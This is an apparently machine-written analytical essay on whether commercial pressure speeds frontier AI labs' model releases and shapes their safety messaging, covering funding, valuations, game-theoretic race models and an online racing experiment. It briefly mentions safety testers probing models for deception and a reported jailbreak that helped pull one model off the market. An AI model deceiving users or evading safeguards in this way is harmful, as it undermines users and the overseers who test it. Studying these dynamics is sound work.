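# Do commercial incentives distort how fast frontier AI labs release models and how they talk about safety?

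## How a release decision is made and what it would mean for money to distort it

Frontier AI labs are companies that train models at or near the highest current capability. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude and Google DeepMind makes Gemini. Their competitors include Meta, xAI (the maker of Grok, now part of SpaceX) and Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. Several of these companies say publicly that their models could help people carry out cyberattacks or build weapons. They also sell these models, and a rival may release a better one next month.

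Critics suspect that money distorts both release speed and safety framing. Release speed is how soon a finished model reaches customers and how soon the next one follows. Safety framing is how a lab describes its models' dangers and its own caution to the public, customers, governments and investors. Testing the suspicion requires some idea of what an undistorted decision would look like, which is hard to define.

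### From training run to general release

A new model starts with a training run, in which it learns for weeks or months from an enormous body of text, code and images. More training then turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and can carry out long tasks. Staff usually get it next, to write code with it and find its odd habits. The model can therefore be useful to the company well before any customer sees it.

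Meanwhile, safety testers try to get the model to help make a bioweapon or break into a computer network, and look for signs that it deceives its users. The lab compares the results with its safety framework, the written rules on which safeguards each capability requires. It publishes a system card with the model, describing the tests and the known risks. Outside bodies, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, may also test the model. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) welcomed that access but said such testing is of limited use if the testers cannot verify that a model is safe to release and the company is free to ignore them.

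Labs often launch a model in stages. In June 2026 Anthropic gave limited access to Mythos, a model strong in cybersecurity. Evans (2026) noted that the company calls Mythos too powerful for general release. Everyone else could buy Fable 5. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes it as the same model with aggressive guardrails on biology and hacking.

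Release decisions belong to the lab, which in practice means the chief executive and a few senior people, sometimes with a board committee that can object. In 2026 the White House also began to intervene. It did so over Mythos, although it has no specific authority to block a model, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. In late June it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and began approving customers one by one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, called this arrangement "maximally terrible". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the government that it was not the company's preferred long-term model, but complied.

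A lab in a hurry can't shorten the training run much without accepting a weaker model, but it can save time on the steps that follow. It can give testers five days instead of twenty, or let them test an earlier version than the one it ships. It can fix a problem without testing again, publish the system card a few weeks late, or skip the limited release stage. An extra day of testing doesn't always delay sales by a day, though. Mowshowitz thinks the first few weeks of government review are mostly "free", because other launch work takes that time anyway, and adds that many releases feel rushed. A lab can also save time harmlessly by automating its tests, which gives the same results sooner. A short gap between training and launch is therefore a reason to ask questions, but not yet evidence that the lab weakened its safety checks.

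### Where the money presses

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and the stock opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, ABC News, 2026). Private investors had valued it at $965 billion in May. After the banks exercised their option to buy more shares, the offering totaled $93.5 billion, according to Anthropic's closing announcement (2026). The company also sold $26 billion of shares privately to seven technology companies, the announcement said.

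OpenAI is still private, and its figures come from leaks. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) described a funding round in early November that valued the company at $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that annualized revenue (a recent period's sales extrapolated to twelve months) was about $50 billion at the end of that month. That figure had been flat for two months and was about 20% below the company's plan.

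Sums this large can put pressure on a release decision through at least four channels. The most direct is the revenue a lab loses while a rival has the better model on sale. Dean W. Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, made this argument in a June 2026 essay, "35 thoughts on what has happened and what America should do" (key passage reproduced in Willison 2026). Ball wrote that a frontier model is very expensive to train and that the lab earns much of the money back in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. He argued that "every week of delay" shortens that period. Ball had a stake in the issue, since Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* reported that same month that OpenAI had hired him as head of strategic futures, and his essay complained about government delays of the kind then holding up an OpenAI model.

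Still, prices that summer support his claim. Axios reported that Fable 5 went on sale at double the price of Anthropic's Opus models. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* reported that in July, Meta, SpaceX and Moonshot all released cheaper competitors within eight days. Contrary Research's *The Frontier AI Price Wars Continue* reported that Anthropic itself soon offered Opus 5, with comparable coding performance, at half the price of Fable 5. A lead is hard to keep because rivals learn just from seeing that something works. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release.

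Delaying a launch by a week costs a lab only the extra revenue the new model would have earned, because the old model continues to sell. OpenAI's revenue of $50 billion a year is a little under $1 billion a week. If the new model would have added a tenth of that (an invented figure, for scale), each week of delay would cost roughly $100 million. A lost week is also about a fifteenth of the median gap between large steps at the frontier, which the investor Tomasz Tunguz found to be about three and a half months in data that start in November 2025.

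The calculation assumes that rivals' schedules determine when the window closes, whatever the lab does. If every lab had to wait the same extra week, the window would move without shrinking, and most of Ball's cost would disappear. The calculation also assumes that customers switch to whichever model is best, and Tunguz doubts they will keep doing so once cheaper models are good enough. Releasing early does not always pay, either. The Wall Street Journal's sources partly blamed OpenAI's flat autumn on the poor reception of GPT-6.2. By contrast, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said growth had picked up after it launched GPT-5.6 Sol in June, though he also credited other products.

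A second channel is the need to raise money for computing power. Deutscher cites a July report that OpenAI has more than $665 billion of chip and data-centre commitments. The company expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, and a source told Forlini that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet, which would last less than three years at that pace. So it has to keep going back to investors. In October it cut the valuation it was seeking to $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) cites sources who called that round an "opportunistic" bridge to a share sale. By December OpenAI was struggling to fill a $20 billion round, and Forlini names slowing revenue as a possible reason. A lab in that position has a motive to release a strong model before investors decide. Ball drew a similar link between release and data-centre investment,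 arguing that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve only the hundred or so companies that a government will allow access.

Anthropic's share sale gave it more cash but hardly reduced its need for it. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports revenue of $16.2 billion for the first half of 2026 and a loss of $104 billion over nine months, much of it from a one-off charge. Google and Meta can pay for AI out of advertising profits, so the need for cash ought to matter less for them.

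Valuation also affects employees directly, because they own shares. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, found in Anthropic's filings about 1.8 billion staff options at an average price of $2.91, plus over 1.1 billion shares' worth of other equity pay. At the first day's close, that came to more than $270 billion in a company of about 5,300 employees. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth…*, put the average stake above $40 million. A one percent move in the share price changes the value of the staff's holdings by nearly $3 billion. The price also depends heavily on impressions. Shortly before the sale, one shareholder reportedly suggested aiming for about $1 trillion rather than the $1.5 trillion that the company wanted and got.

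Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, a pledge that Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) valued at $112 billion. The pledge weakens the case that they rush releases to fund their own spending. They still have a financial interest, since they have reasons to want more money to give away, and the pledge covers only seven people out of thousands.

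Customers' trust is the last of the four, and the only one that regularly encourages caution. A bank that builds on a model does not want it to leak data or write sabotaged code, so a lab can lose business by launching too soon. But customers also dislike restrictions and surprises. Fable 5 was off the market within weeks of its launch, after a reported jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) and government pressure. Evans then asked how anyone could build a company around a model "that could be turned off tomorrow". A lab that listens to such customers will test for the failures they would notice, but it gains much less from testing for harms to other people.

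### Three yardsticks for distortion

Distortion here means a gap between what a lab does or says and what it would do or say without the commercial pressure in question. The trouble is the "would". People who argue about whether a launch was rushed are often comparing it with different things:

1. The lab's own stated standard. Did it finish the tests and install the safeguards that it had promised, before it released?
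2. The common-rule standard. Would the lab have waited longer, or tested more, if one enforceable rule had bound all its rivals too?
3. The social standard. Was this the best date once everybody's gains and losses count, including those of people who never chose to use the model?

Suppose a lab's framework requires four weeks of tests. The lab runs them all, finds nothing alarming and launches on day 29 because a rival will launch on day 30. The release meets the lab's own standard, but it fails the common-rule standard because managers at both companies would have liked another month of testing if the other had agreed to the same. If the model is also very good at finding security holes in software, and hospitals could use the month gained by launching early to patch theirs, the early date may be the best one for society even though both labs regret it.

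Each way of judging a release has a weakness. A lab's stated standard is the easiest to check, but the lab wrote it and may have set it low enough to meet easily. If commercial pressure led the lab to weaken the standard a month before launch, checking the release against the new version would not reveal that pressure.

The common-rule standard identifies what economists call a race to the bottom, in which all labs cut safety although all would prefer that none did. But labs that could agree to wait would also enjoy less competition and higher prices for longer, so a date they all prefer isn't necessarily safe. The standard also depends on which labs it includes. Andrew Curran, whom Mowshowitz quotes, warned during the GPT-5.6 affair that Chinese labs, roughly nine months behind, would start to close the gap if only American releases slowed. Mowshowitz accepted the nine-month estimate but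 was less worried, because a two-month delay would still leave a seven-month lead.

The social standard is the one most people ultimately care about, but nobody can tell from a record whether a lab has met it. It depends on externalities, the harms and benefits that fall on people other than the decision-maker, and for new models, estimates of these are mostly guesses. A lab can also fail this standard by releasing too slowly.

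### Loud warnings, quiet ones, and the motives behind them

The four channels mostly push release speed in one direction, but they push safety framing in both. A lab gains from playing danger down when it wants to reassure a nervous corporate customer, a fund manager or a regulator, and from playing it up when danger helps sell the product. A model too powerful for general release sounds worth paying double for. Warnings may also lead to rules that only rich companies can afford to follow, which is a form of regulatory capture. The balance between these incentives can shift quickly. An official told Axios, in a remark Mowshowitz quotes, that the government stepped in over GPT-5.6 because of its "Mythos-like" capability. Since then, a lab that boasts about its model's hacking skills has risked delaying its own launch.

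Some decisions are consistent with both safety and commercial motives. Anthropic disclosed in the release notes for its June models that it had limited Claude's help with building frontier models, and that users would not see when the limit applied. Evans pointed out that developers might get poor or broken code without being told. Either a fear of runaway AI development or a wish not to help competitors would give a company reason to do this.

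Any safety statement has three possible explanations. Before he rang the opening bell on the day of the share sale, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI will go very differently if people are "obsessed with safety" than if they pay it little attention. He may believe this because of the evidence. He may have said it for its effect on an audience about to price his company. Or he may believe it sincerely, but his company's interest may have biased the belief or his choice of which true things to say that morning. Psychologists call this last process motivated reasoning, and they can produce it in experiments with honest people.

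Different evidence would reveal each of the three. If a statement is strategic, private messages should at some point contradict it, so it is worth reading court records and the S-1, the legally binding disclosure a company files before it sells shares. A company should stand by a sincere statement even when what is profitable changes. Sincere but biased belief is the hardest to detect because the private messages will match the public ones. The sign of it is a run of honest errors that all favour the company.

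According to the Effective Altruism Forum post on Fable 5, a leading story for how AI turns out well is that a careful lab gains a real lead and then uses it to slow down and do safety work. The story may well be true, but it is also very convenient for anyone who holds shares in a careful lab. Until the lab slows down, following the story means making the same launches that a purely commercial company would choose.

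## Economic models of release speed under competition and market pressure

Two labs might each release a new AI model in the same week even though both would like to test longer. Economists have built several economic models in which labs do this and regret it, even though they judge the risk correctly. The simplest can be worked through with a little arithmetic.

### Two labs and one round of testing

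In this invented game, two labs each choose between releasing a model in the first period and testing it first, then releasing it in the second period if it passes. The labs build their models in much the same way, so either both are safe or both are unsafe, and there is a 20% chance that they are unsafe. A safe model earns its lab 40 in every period it is on sale. Releasing an unsafe model costs its lab 200 in lawsuits, repairs and lost customers, and the lab then withdraws it. Testing always detects an unsafe model. A lab that releases alone in the first period also wins customers who stay with it, which takes 20 of its rival's profit in the second period.

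If both labs wait, each earns nothing in the first period and then 40 with 80% probability, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 40 = 32. If both release early, each earns an average of 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 200 = −8 in the first period. The second period is still worth 32, because a safe model stays on sale, for a total of 24. If only one lab releases early, it loses the same average of 8 in the first period but then earns 60 with 80% probability, for a total of −8 + 48 = 40. The lab that waited gets 0.8 × 20 = 16.

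| Expected profit of one lab | Its rival waits | Its rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| It waits | 32 | 16 |
| It releases early | 40 | 24 |

Releasing early earns a lab 8 more whether its rival releases early or waits. Both labs therefore release early and earn 24 each, when they could have earned 32 each by waiting. Neither lab is reckless, and both would gladly sign a binding agreement to test first, so both releases fail the common-rule standard. Any such rule has to bind both labs, because a government review that delayed only one would leave that lab with 16 and its rival with 40.

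The trap depends on the 20 in profit that a lone early mover takes from its rival. Releasing early costs a lab 8 in the first period whatever the rival does, and the lab then gains 80% of the shifted profit or avoids losing it. If the shifted profit were below 10, this benefit would be less than 8 and both labs would choose to wait.

With 20 at stake, both labs also wait if an accident from an unsafe release would lose them more than 240. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that this kind of trap, usually called a prisoner's dilemma, isn't one, and has sliders for readers to set their own estimate of the chance of doom. Such estimates matter because a modest change in the expected loss can switch both labs in the game from racing to waiting.

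However, the 200 is only the lab's own loss. If an unsafe release also did 1,000 of damage to people who had never used the model, every number in the table would stay the same.

### Too early, and sometimes too late

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) analyzes a much more general version of this game. Two firms split the market, their tests can miss a danger, and the risks of their products can range from unrelated to identical. The paper compares what the firms do when they compete with what they would do if they coordinated to maximize their joint profit.

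With perfect testing, the outcome depends on whether the gain from releasing first exceeds the loss a firm should expect from serving the whole market a period too soon. The gain equals the probability that both products turn out to be safe, multiplied by the extra market share that a first mover keeps. If the gain is larger, each firm releases early, whatever it expects the other to do.

Choi and colleagues list several reasons to expect a large first-mover advantage for AI labs. Users' prompts and corrections help improve the model, a lab with a better model can use it to build the next one faster, and customers find it a nuisance to switch. But *Unit economics vs the singularity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that labs don't benefit from high switching costs, so a lab that can't offer the cheapest model has to keep offering the best one. That would weaken the lasting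 reward for being first, but perhaps not the race, because a lab whose customers leave for two months and then come back still loses two months of revenue from them.

Labs have more reason to race when their technology is similar. Releasing first to lock in customers raises profit only if the rival's product is also safe, because if it is unsafe, the first mover gets the whole market anyway. Labs that build in the same way are more likely to both have safe products, so a head start is more often valuable. If the risks in the worked game were independent, both models would be safe only 64% of the time, and the shifted profit would have to exceed 12.5, instead of 10, before the labs raced. Frontier labs use broadly similar methods, so the lower threshold seems more realistic.

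Labs can also race solely because each expects the other to. In the setting of Choi and colleagues, a firm that releases alone serves everybody and so carries the whole expected loss, while two early firms carry half each. The worked game can reflect this by doubling the lone early mover's first-period profit and its accident costs, so that it loses 16 on average instead of 8. With a shifted profit of 15, a lab whose rival waits makes 32 by waiting and 28 by going early, so it waits. If its rival goes early, the lab makes 24 by going early too and 20 by waiting, so it goes early. Both outcomes are self-sustaining, and which one happens depends on what each lab expects the other to do. Choi and colleagues call the bad outcome, in which both go early, a race driven by fear of missing out, and a rumour about a competitor's launch date would be enough to start one.

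Competition can also make firms too slow. Suppose tests are so poor that only a real release shows whether the technology is safe. If two firms have similar products, each can learn this by watching the other, without taking the risk itself. Both may then hold back, hoping the other goes first, even though their joint profit would be higher if they released. AI labs do learn from each other's releases. When a reported jailbreak helped push Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market, every other lab could learn something about its own safeguards without having to withdraw a model.

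The direction of the distortion depends partly on how dangerous the technology is. In one version of the model, an accident costs a firm as much as it earns in one safe period, and the first mover keeps three quarters of the market. Below a 50% chance of danger, coordinated firms would also release at once, so competition causes no distortion. Between 50% and 60%, a race to the bottom can occur. Between 60% and about 73%, firms can release too late. Above that, no firm releases early, with or without competition. These thresholds are high because accidents cost the firm little in this version, and higher accident costs would lower all of them.

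Even a firm with no rivals, or a group of firms that coordinate, picks the socially best release date only if the share of the harm it pays for matches the share of the benefit it keeps. If customers gain 4 for each 1 of profit, for example, the firm captures a fifth of the benefit and should pay for a fifth of the harm. It will release too late if it has to pay for all of the harm, and too early if it pays for none. Choi and colleagues show that two competing firms can still release too early even after a government has set liability at exactly the right level.

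### Racing to build the thing in the first place

The models discussed so far assume that the products already exist. Older race models cover the development stage, and therefore how quickly one AI model follows another. The original, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), describes n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

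The last parameter is enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If no team knows its own capability or anyone else's, every team chooses a safety level of s = µ/(e × n), capped at 1, which is full safety. With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams take half the possible precautions and face a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams, the chance rises to 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams leads them to take every precaution.

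In the model, the risk rises from 50% to 67% when two fully hostile teams each learn their own capability, because a team that knows it is weak can only win by cutting safety. This result counts against the view that more openness about capabilities will calm the race.

However, this economic model assumes that the race ends when one lab wins. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each released many frontier models, and no release has ended the competition. Labs that expect another round next quarter have less reason to risk everything to win the current one.

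*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or beats people across most mental work. Each firm divides a budget between speed and safety. In the model, as the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share of its budget into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster, even if the industry's total budget does not grow.

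They also find, more surprisingly, that firms may join a race even when their expected payoff is negative. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a disaster would cost a company 100 whoever caused it, and that its rivals will cause one with 30% probability. The company's expected payoff from staying out is then −30. Joining raises the chance of disaster to 35%, but gives the company a one in four chance of winning 80 if there is no disaster. Its expected payoff from joining is −35 + 0.65 × 0.25 × 80 = −22, so joining is still better than staying out. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

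In this model, a firm acting out of self-interest can believe its own warnings of catastrophe, race anyway and also ask the government to slow everybody down. Warning of catastrophe while building the technology therefore can't settle whether a lab leader is sincere, although people often take it as proof that the warnings are fake.

Giving every firm a larger budget always brings AGI forward. When only a few firms are racing, it may also make AGI safer, because they can afford more safety work while still moving faster. That benefit disappears when there are many firms. A government that restricted computing power without considering how many labs were competing could therefore make AGI less safe.

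### Who stops first?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange, then ask why stopping should be so hard if everybody wants it.

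In one economic model, two firms advance a technology, and each new step risks a disaster that wipes out both. Either firm can stop for good and keep earning money from what it has built, but its profits shrink if the other continues. The risk ends only when both have stopped.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race has a ceiling. The ceiling is the level of technology at which a firm would stop even if it wrongly believed that its rival's technology would stay at today's level. This is the most optimistic belief a competitor can hold, because any further progress would put it ahead. The firm compares the percentage by which one more step would raise its profits with the chance that the step causes a disaster, and it stops when the chance of disaster reaches the percentage gain.

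No firm takes the technology past that level. If one firm stops there, its rival sees that it has stopped for good, so the rival's best move is to stop too. The first firm expects this, so it can safely stop. The technology also always gets at least as far as a monopolist would take it.

Rivalry can put the ceiling well above the floor. In one of the paper's examples, the firms stop after about 1.0 unit of progress when they split the market evenly regardless of what they do. If market share depends moderately on who is ahead, the floor rises to about 1.9 and the ceiling to about 3.5. Competition therefore leads firms to take the technology further into danger, but only up to a limit.

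That reassurance depends on each firm seeing the other stop. If a stop takes time to detect, the rival pulls ahead and the danger keeps growing in the meantime, so each firm would rather stop second. The result is a war of attrition, in which holding out hurts both firms but each hopes the other will give in first. If the delay is short, the race overshoots the ceiling only slightly, roughly in proportion to the delay. If it is long enough, neither firm ever has a reason to stop first, and racing until disaster becomes one possible equilibrium.

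In the paper's main numerical example, if a unit of time is a year, disaster would arrive after about one year on average, and endless racing sustains itself only if a firm needs more than fifteen years to notice that its rival has stopped. This suggests that slow detection alone isn't the biggest danger.

The outcome is worse when Fudenberg and Koh let each firm suspect that the other will never stop under any circumstances. With the same numbers and an average detection delay of two years, their formulas imply that if each firm sees less than about a 9% chance that the other is willing to stop, both race until disaster in every possible outcome. Between 9% and about 17%, they may stop together or race forever. Above that, racing forever is no longer a safe choice for either firm, though some risk of it remains. At middling levels of trust, faster detection can help or hurt, because it also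 reduces what a firm loses by continuing until it has proof that the other has stopped.

In practice, outsiders notice a delayed release within days. It is much harder to tell whether a lab has stopped training, since it can keep selling its old model while it trains a new one in private. Under the economic model, agreements about release dates are therefore more promising than agreements about research. Real labs can also restart after a pause, which the economic model doesn't allow, so a rival's pause gives a lab less reason to stop.

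### How much of the speed comes from competition

The models discussed so far predict the direction of effects but rarely their size. Gan (2026) tries to estimate the size in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In Gan's model, three labs go through a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research, which makes every later step less dangerous.

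In this model, racing labs get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint value, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

There are two reasons for the gap. One is an externality: each of the three labs counts only a third of the danger that its own research adds, because the other two bear the rest. The other is the contest, since arriving early improves a lab's odds of becoming the market leader. Gan expresses this as a hurdle, the cut in danger that a lab demands before it accepts one more month of delay:

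hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner (set at one half), and κ measures how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning. With three labs, the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. Under the common rule, the hurdle is r, or 0.25% a month.

The share of the gap that the contest explains depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest but leaving the externality lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If every lab instead counts all the danger it adds while the contest continues, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes only the last 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger gives every other reason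 to hurry three times as much weight relative to the danger. The contest's average share over both orders is 65%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's shares are 69% and 20%, and the average is 44%.

I'd be wary of quoting any of these percentages as a finding about real labs — and so is the paper itself.

 

The 18 months is an input taken, like the 75%, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, and chose κ to produce that share. This method therefore attributes to the contest any speed that the other causes don't explain. If labs would actually move more slowly, the fitted contest would be weaker. Nobody has measured κ, and the results are very sensitive to it. The labs take 29 months if κ is halved, but if it is doubled they put everything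 they can into research and finish in under 15.

The fitted value doesn't sound extreme. It implies that a lab one year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of ending up as the market leader, compared with a one-in-three chance if it had no lead. The 69-month figure is harder to believe, because it requires labs to cut capability research to 0.06% of their computing power. If the rule can add at most a year, the best result is 30 months and a 47% chance of catastrophe, a much smaller gain.

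Restraint by one lab achieves even less. If a single lab adopts the coordinated pace, its rivals slow down somewhat, and the industry gets 27% of the safety benefit of a common rule. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, sets no limit on speed, so in this model it does not slow the race.

Gan finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their discoveries immediately. Choi and colleagues, who study release dates, find that similar technology encourages racing. These results seem to conflict, but labs with similar technology can still gain a lead over each other, which immediate publication would prevent.

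### A launch before a funding round

Pressure from investors can be enough to make a lab rush, even if the lab has no rivals and the investors can't be fooled. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) showed this for ordinary companies. In Stein's model, managers can raise this year's earnings by giving up a larger amount next year, for example by skimping on customer service. Shareholders see the earnings but not the skimping. Since high earnings usually mean a healthy company, the share price goes up, which tempts managers who care about today's price to skimp.

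Shareholders know this, so they subtract the inflation they expect from reported earnings and, on average, pay the right price. Managers inflate earnings anyway, because shareholders would subtract the usual amount from an honest company's earnings too, making the company look worse than it is.

The waste can be large. In Stein's model, managers borrow from next year's earnings until one more dollar today costs them (1 + r)/(1 − w) × (1 + w × a/r) next year, where r is the return that shareholders require, w is the fraction of their own shares that managers are about to sell, and a is the part of an earnings surprise that the market treats as permanent. If r and w are 10% and a is one half, managers stop at $1.83. An owner with no plans to sell would stop at $1.10.

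Suppose a lab plans to sell $20 billion of new shares in March. Its next model can be ready in April, or in February if staff skip a round of follow-up tests.

1. Investors can't judge the lab's research directly. They can see launches, benchmark scores and sales, and strong labs tend to have more of all of these. So they pay more for a lab that has just launched something good.
2. The lab launches in February and the price goes up. Any bill for the skipped tests arrives after the sale, perhaps as an emergency fix or a big customer who leaves.
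3. Investors have seen other labs do the same. They expect launches to cluster before funding rounds, and they pay a little less for each one.
4. A lab that waits until April now has a problem. Investors assume that anyone with a good model would have shown it by March, so they take its silence as bad news. If they mark the lab down by 5%, the sale costs its existing owners about $1 billion.

At the illustrative rate of $100 million in lost sales per week of delay, $1 billion equals the sales lost in a ten-week delay. A lab about to raise money could therefore easily face more pressure from investors than from customers. The 5% is a guess, and a disappointing launch could lower the price instead.

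Two predictions follow from Stein's argument, and outsiders could check both. First, pressure should be strongest at companies with the least spare cash, because they must go back to investors soonest, so it should be stronger at OpenAI than at Google or Meta. Second, managers would cut the work that investors can't see. Investors can see a system card and the name of an outside tester on it, but it is much harder for them to see how many days the tester had or whether anybody followed up an odd result. A lab under this pressure would therefore keep publishing its safety documents while doing less of the work behind them.

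Earnings pressure may be weak at AI labs. Stein noted that young companies feel less of it because a start-up's current profits are a poor guide to its future, and investors certainly tolerate enormous losses at AI labs. However, Aghion and Stein (2008) linked firms' choice between growth and profit margins to which of the two the stock market emphasises. Labs' valuations depend largely on growth, so labs are probably tempted to favour launches and revenue.

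The economist Michael Jensen viewed shareholder pressure more favorably, and Stein was partly answering him. Jensen thought the pressure stops managers from wasting money on things they happen to like. He also pointed out that share prices tend to rise when companies announce new investment, which suggests that the market rewards patience. Stein replied that prices should also rise if managers are too impatient, because they then approve only outstanding projects and each approval is very good news. The reply works, but it also shows how hard the theory is to refute. For labs, Jensen's point would be that some delays are waste and that investors who complain about them may be right.

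### Do investors choose the labs that hurry?

Investors might speed up the industry without changing anybody's behaviour. Frontier models cost so much that only a few very rich backers can fund them, and those backers choose labs that look likely to earn them a return. A lab that holds back a finished model for the public good raises less money, buys fewer chips and falls behind. After a few rounds of this, the labs at the frontier are the ones that maximise profit.

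Investors have backed labs that openly limit their pursuit of profit, which is the best objection to the argument that market selection eliminates such labs. OpenAI raised billions while it capped what its investors could earn. Anthropic, which has just completed a record share sale, is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a public purpose against shareholders' returns. Selection eliminates unusual firms only when funding is scarce and many other firms could replace them. There are only a handful of frontier labs, and investors have been extremely eager to own shares in them. A reputation for caution may also attract money, if banks and hospitals prefer to buy from a careful lab.

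That defence may not last. *How the AI labs make profit maybe eventually*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that easy capital has allowed unprofitable ideals to survive, and that labs have roughly one more round of it left. It suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic could perhaps raise $250–500 billion at a valuation of up to $2.5 trillion, but probably not $1 trillion at $4 trillion. OpenAI has already dropped its cap on returns. If the argument is right, labs should become less willing to give up revenue as money gets scarcer. OpenAI is the natural place to look for this change, because it has had difficulty filling its latest round.

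Still, a profit-maximising lab doesn't always rush. In the worked game, two labs that care only about profit wait whenever the shifted profit is below 10 or an accident costs more than 240. Selection by investors explains why labs might pursue profit, but only the race models explain why that would lead them to release early.

### From the models to real labs

Nobody has estimated how much profit a lab takes from its rivals by releasing first, and the result of the worked game depends on that figure. The models also make important simplifications. Most treat the labs as identical, although Google can wait out a bad quarter far more easily than OpenAI can. They assume that labs know the odds of disaster, but people inside the same company disagree greatly about them. The models also don't include the government as a player, although it slowed the release of GPT-5.6.

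The main difficulty is that an early release looks the same whatever caused it. If the two labs put the chance of danger at 10% instead of 20%, the first period is worth 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 200 = 16, so releasing early makes money immediately. Both labs do it, and would do it even if they could sign a binding agreement to wait. These labs release early against their own preference only when they put the chance of danger above one in six. Below that, both prefer to release early, although the public may still bear a risk that the labs leave out of their calculations.

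An outsider who sees two labs launch models in the same week can't tell whether the labs believe the risk is above or below one in six. Finding out would require evidence of how dangerous the labs privately thought their models were, and of what they thought a rival would gain if they waited.

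## Experiments on racing and on judgement under a conflict of interest

Experimenters can set the danger in advance and then see what people choose, which outsiders watching real labs can't do. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, did this with pairs of strangers playing online for small sums. Before collecting any data, they preregistered two hypotheses: that players would choose the unsafe option less often when its maximum risk was 90% instead of 60%, and that players with a taste for gambling would choose it more often. The results supported neither. The "falling behind" finding in the title comes from analyses they added afterwards.

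### A race between imaginary companies

Each player ran an imaginary company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players simultaneously chose between a safe move, which took them one step forward, and an unsafe move, which took them 1.5 steps. The unsafe move also earned more points immediately. If only one player chose it, that player got 2.4 points and the other got 0.6. If both chose it, they got 2 points each, and if both played safe, they got 1 each. From the fifth round on, every round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them.

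Only a player who won or tied could have an accident, which wiped out their earnings from the race. The chance of an accident was the share of the player's moves that had been unsafe, multiplied by the maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version). Someone who won the 60% version after playing unsafe half the time therefore had a 30% chance of losing their earnings.

By the paper's formulas, two players who always choose safe can expect 59 points each. If both always choose unsafe, the expected score is 61 when the maximum risk is 10%, but only 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. After the first round, players chose unsafe 64.0% of the time in the 10% version, 55.8% in the 60% version and 56.4% in the 90% version. Pairs at the two higher risk levels could have made far more money by agreeing to play safe.

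Some of this is an artifact of the game's rules, which heavily reward a small amount of unsafe play. Even in the most dangerous version, a player who makes one unsafe move in nine rounds, against a rival who makes none, takes the whole prize with only a 10% risk of losing it, which is worth about 99 points.

The drop from 64% to 56% is weak evidence that players responded to danger. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% version after seeing their first results and ran it months later. South Africans made up 69% of its players, compared with 23% in the 60% version. In regressions that adjust for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the drop is not statistically significant.

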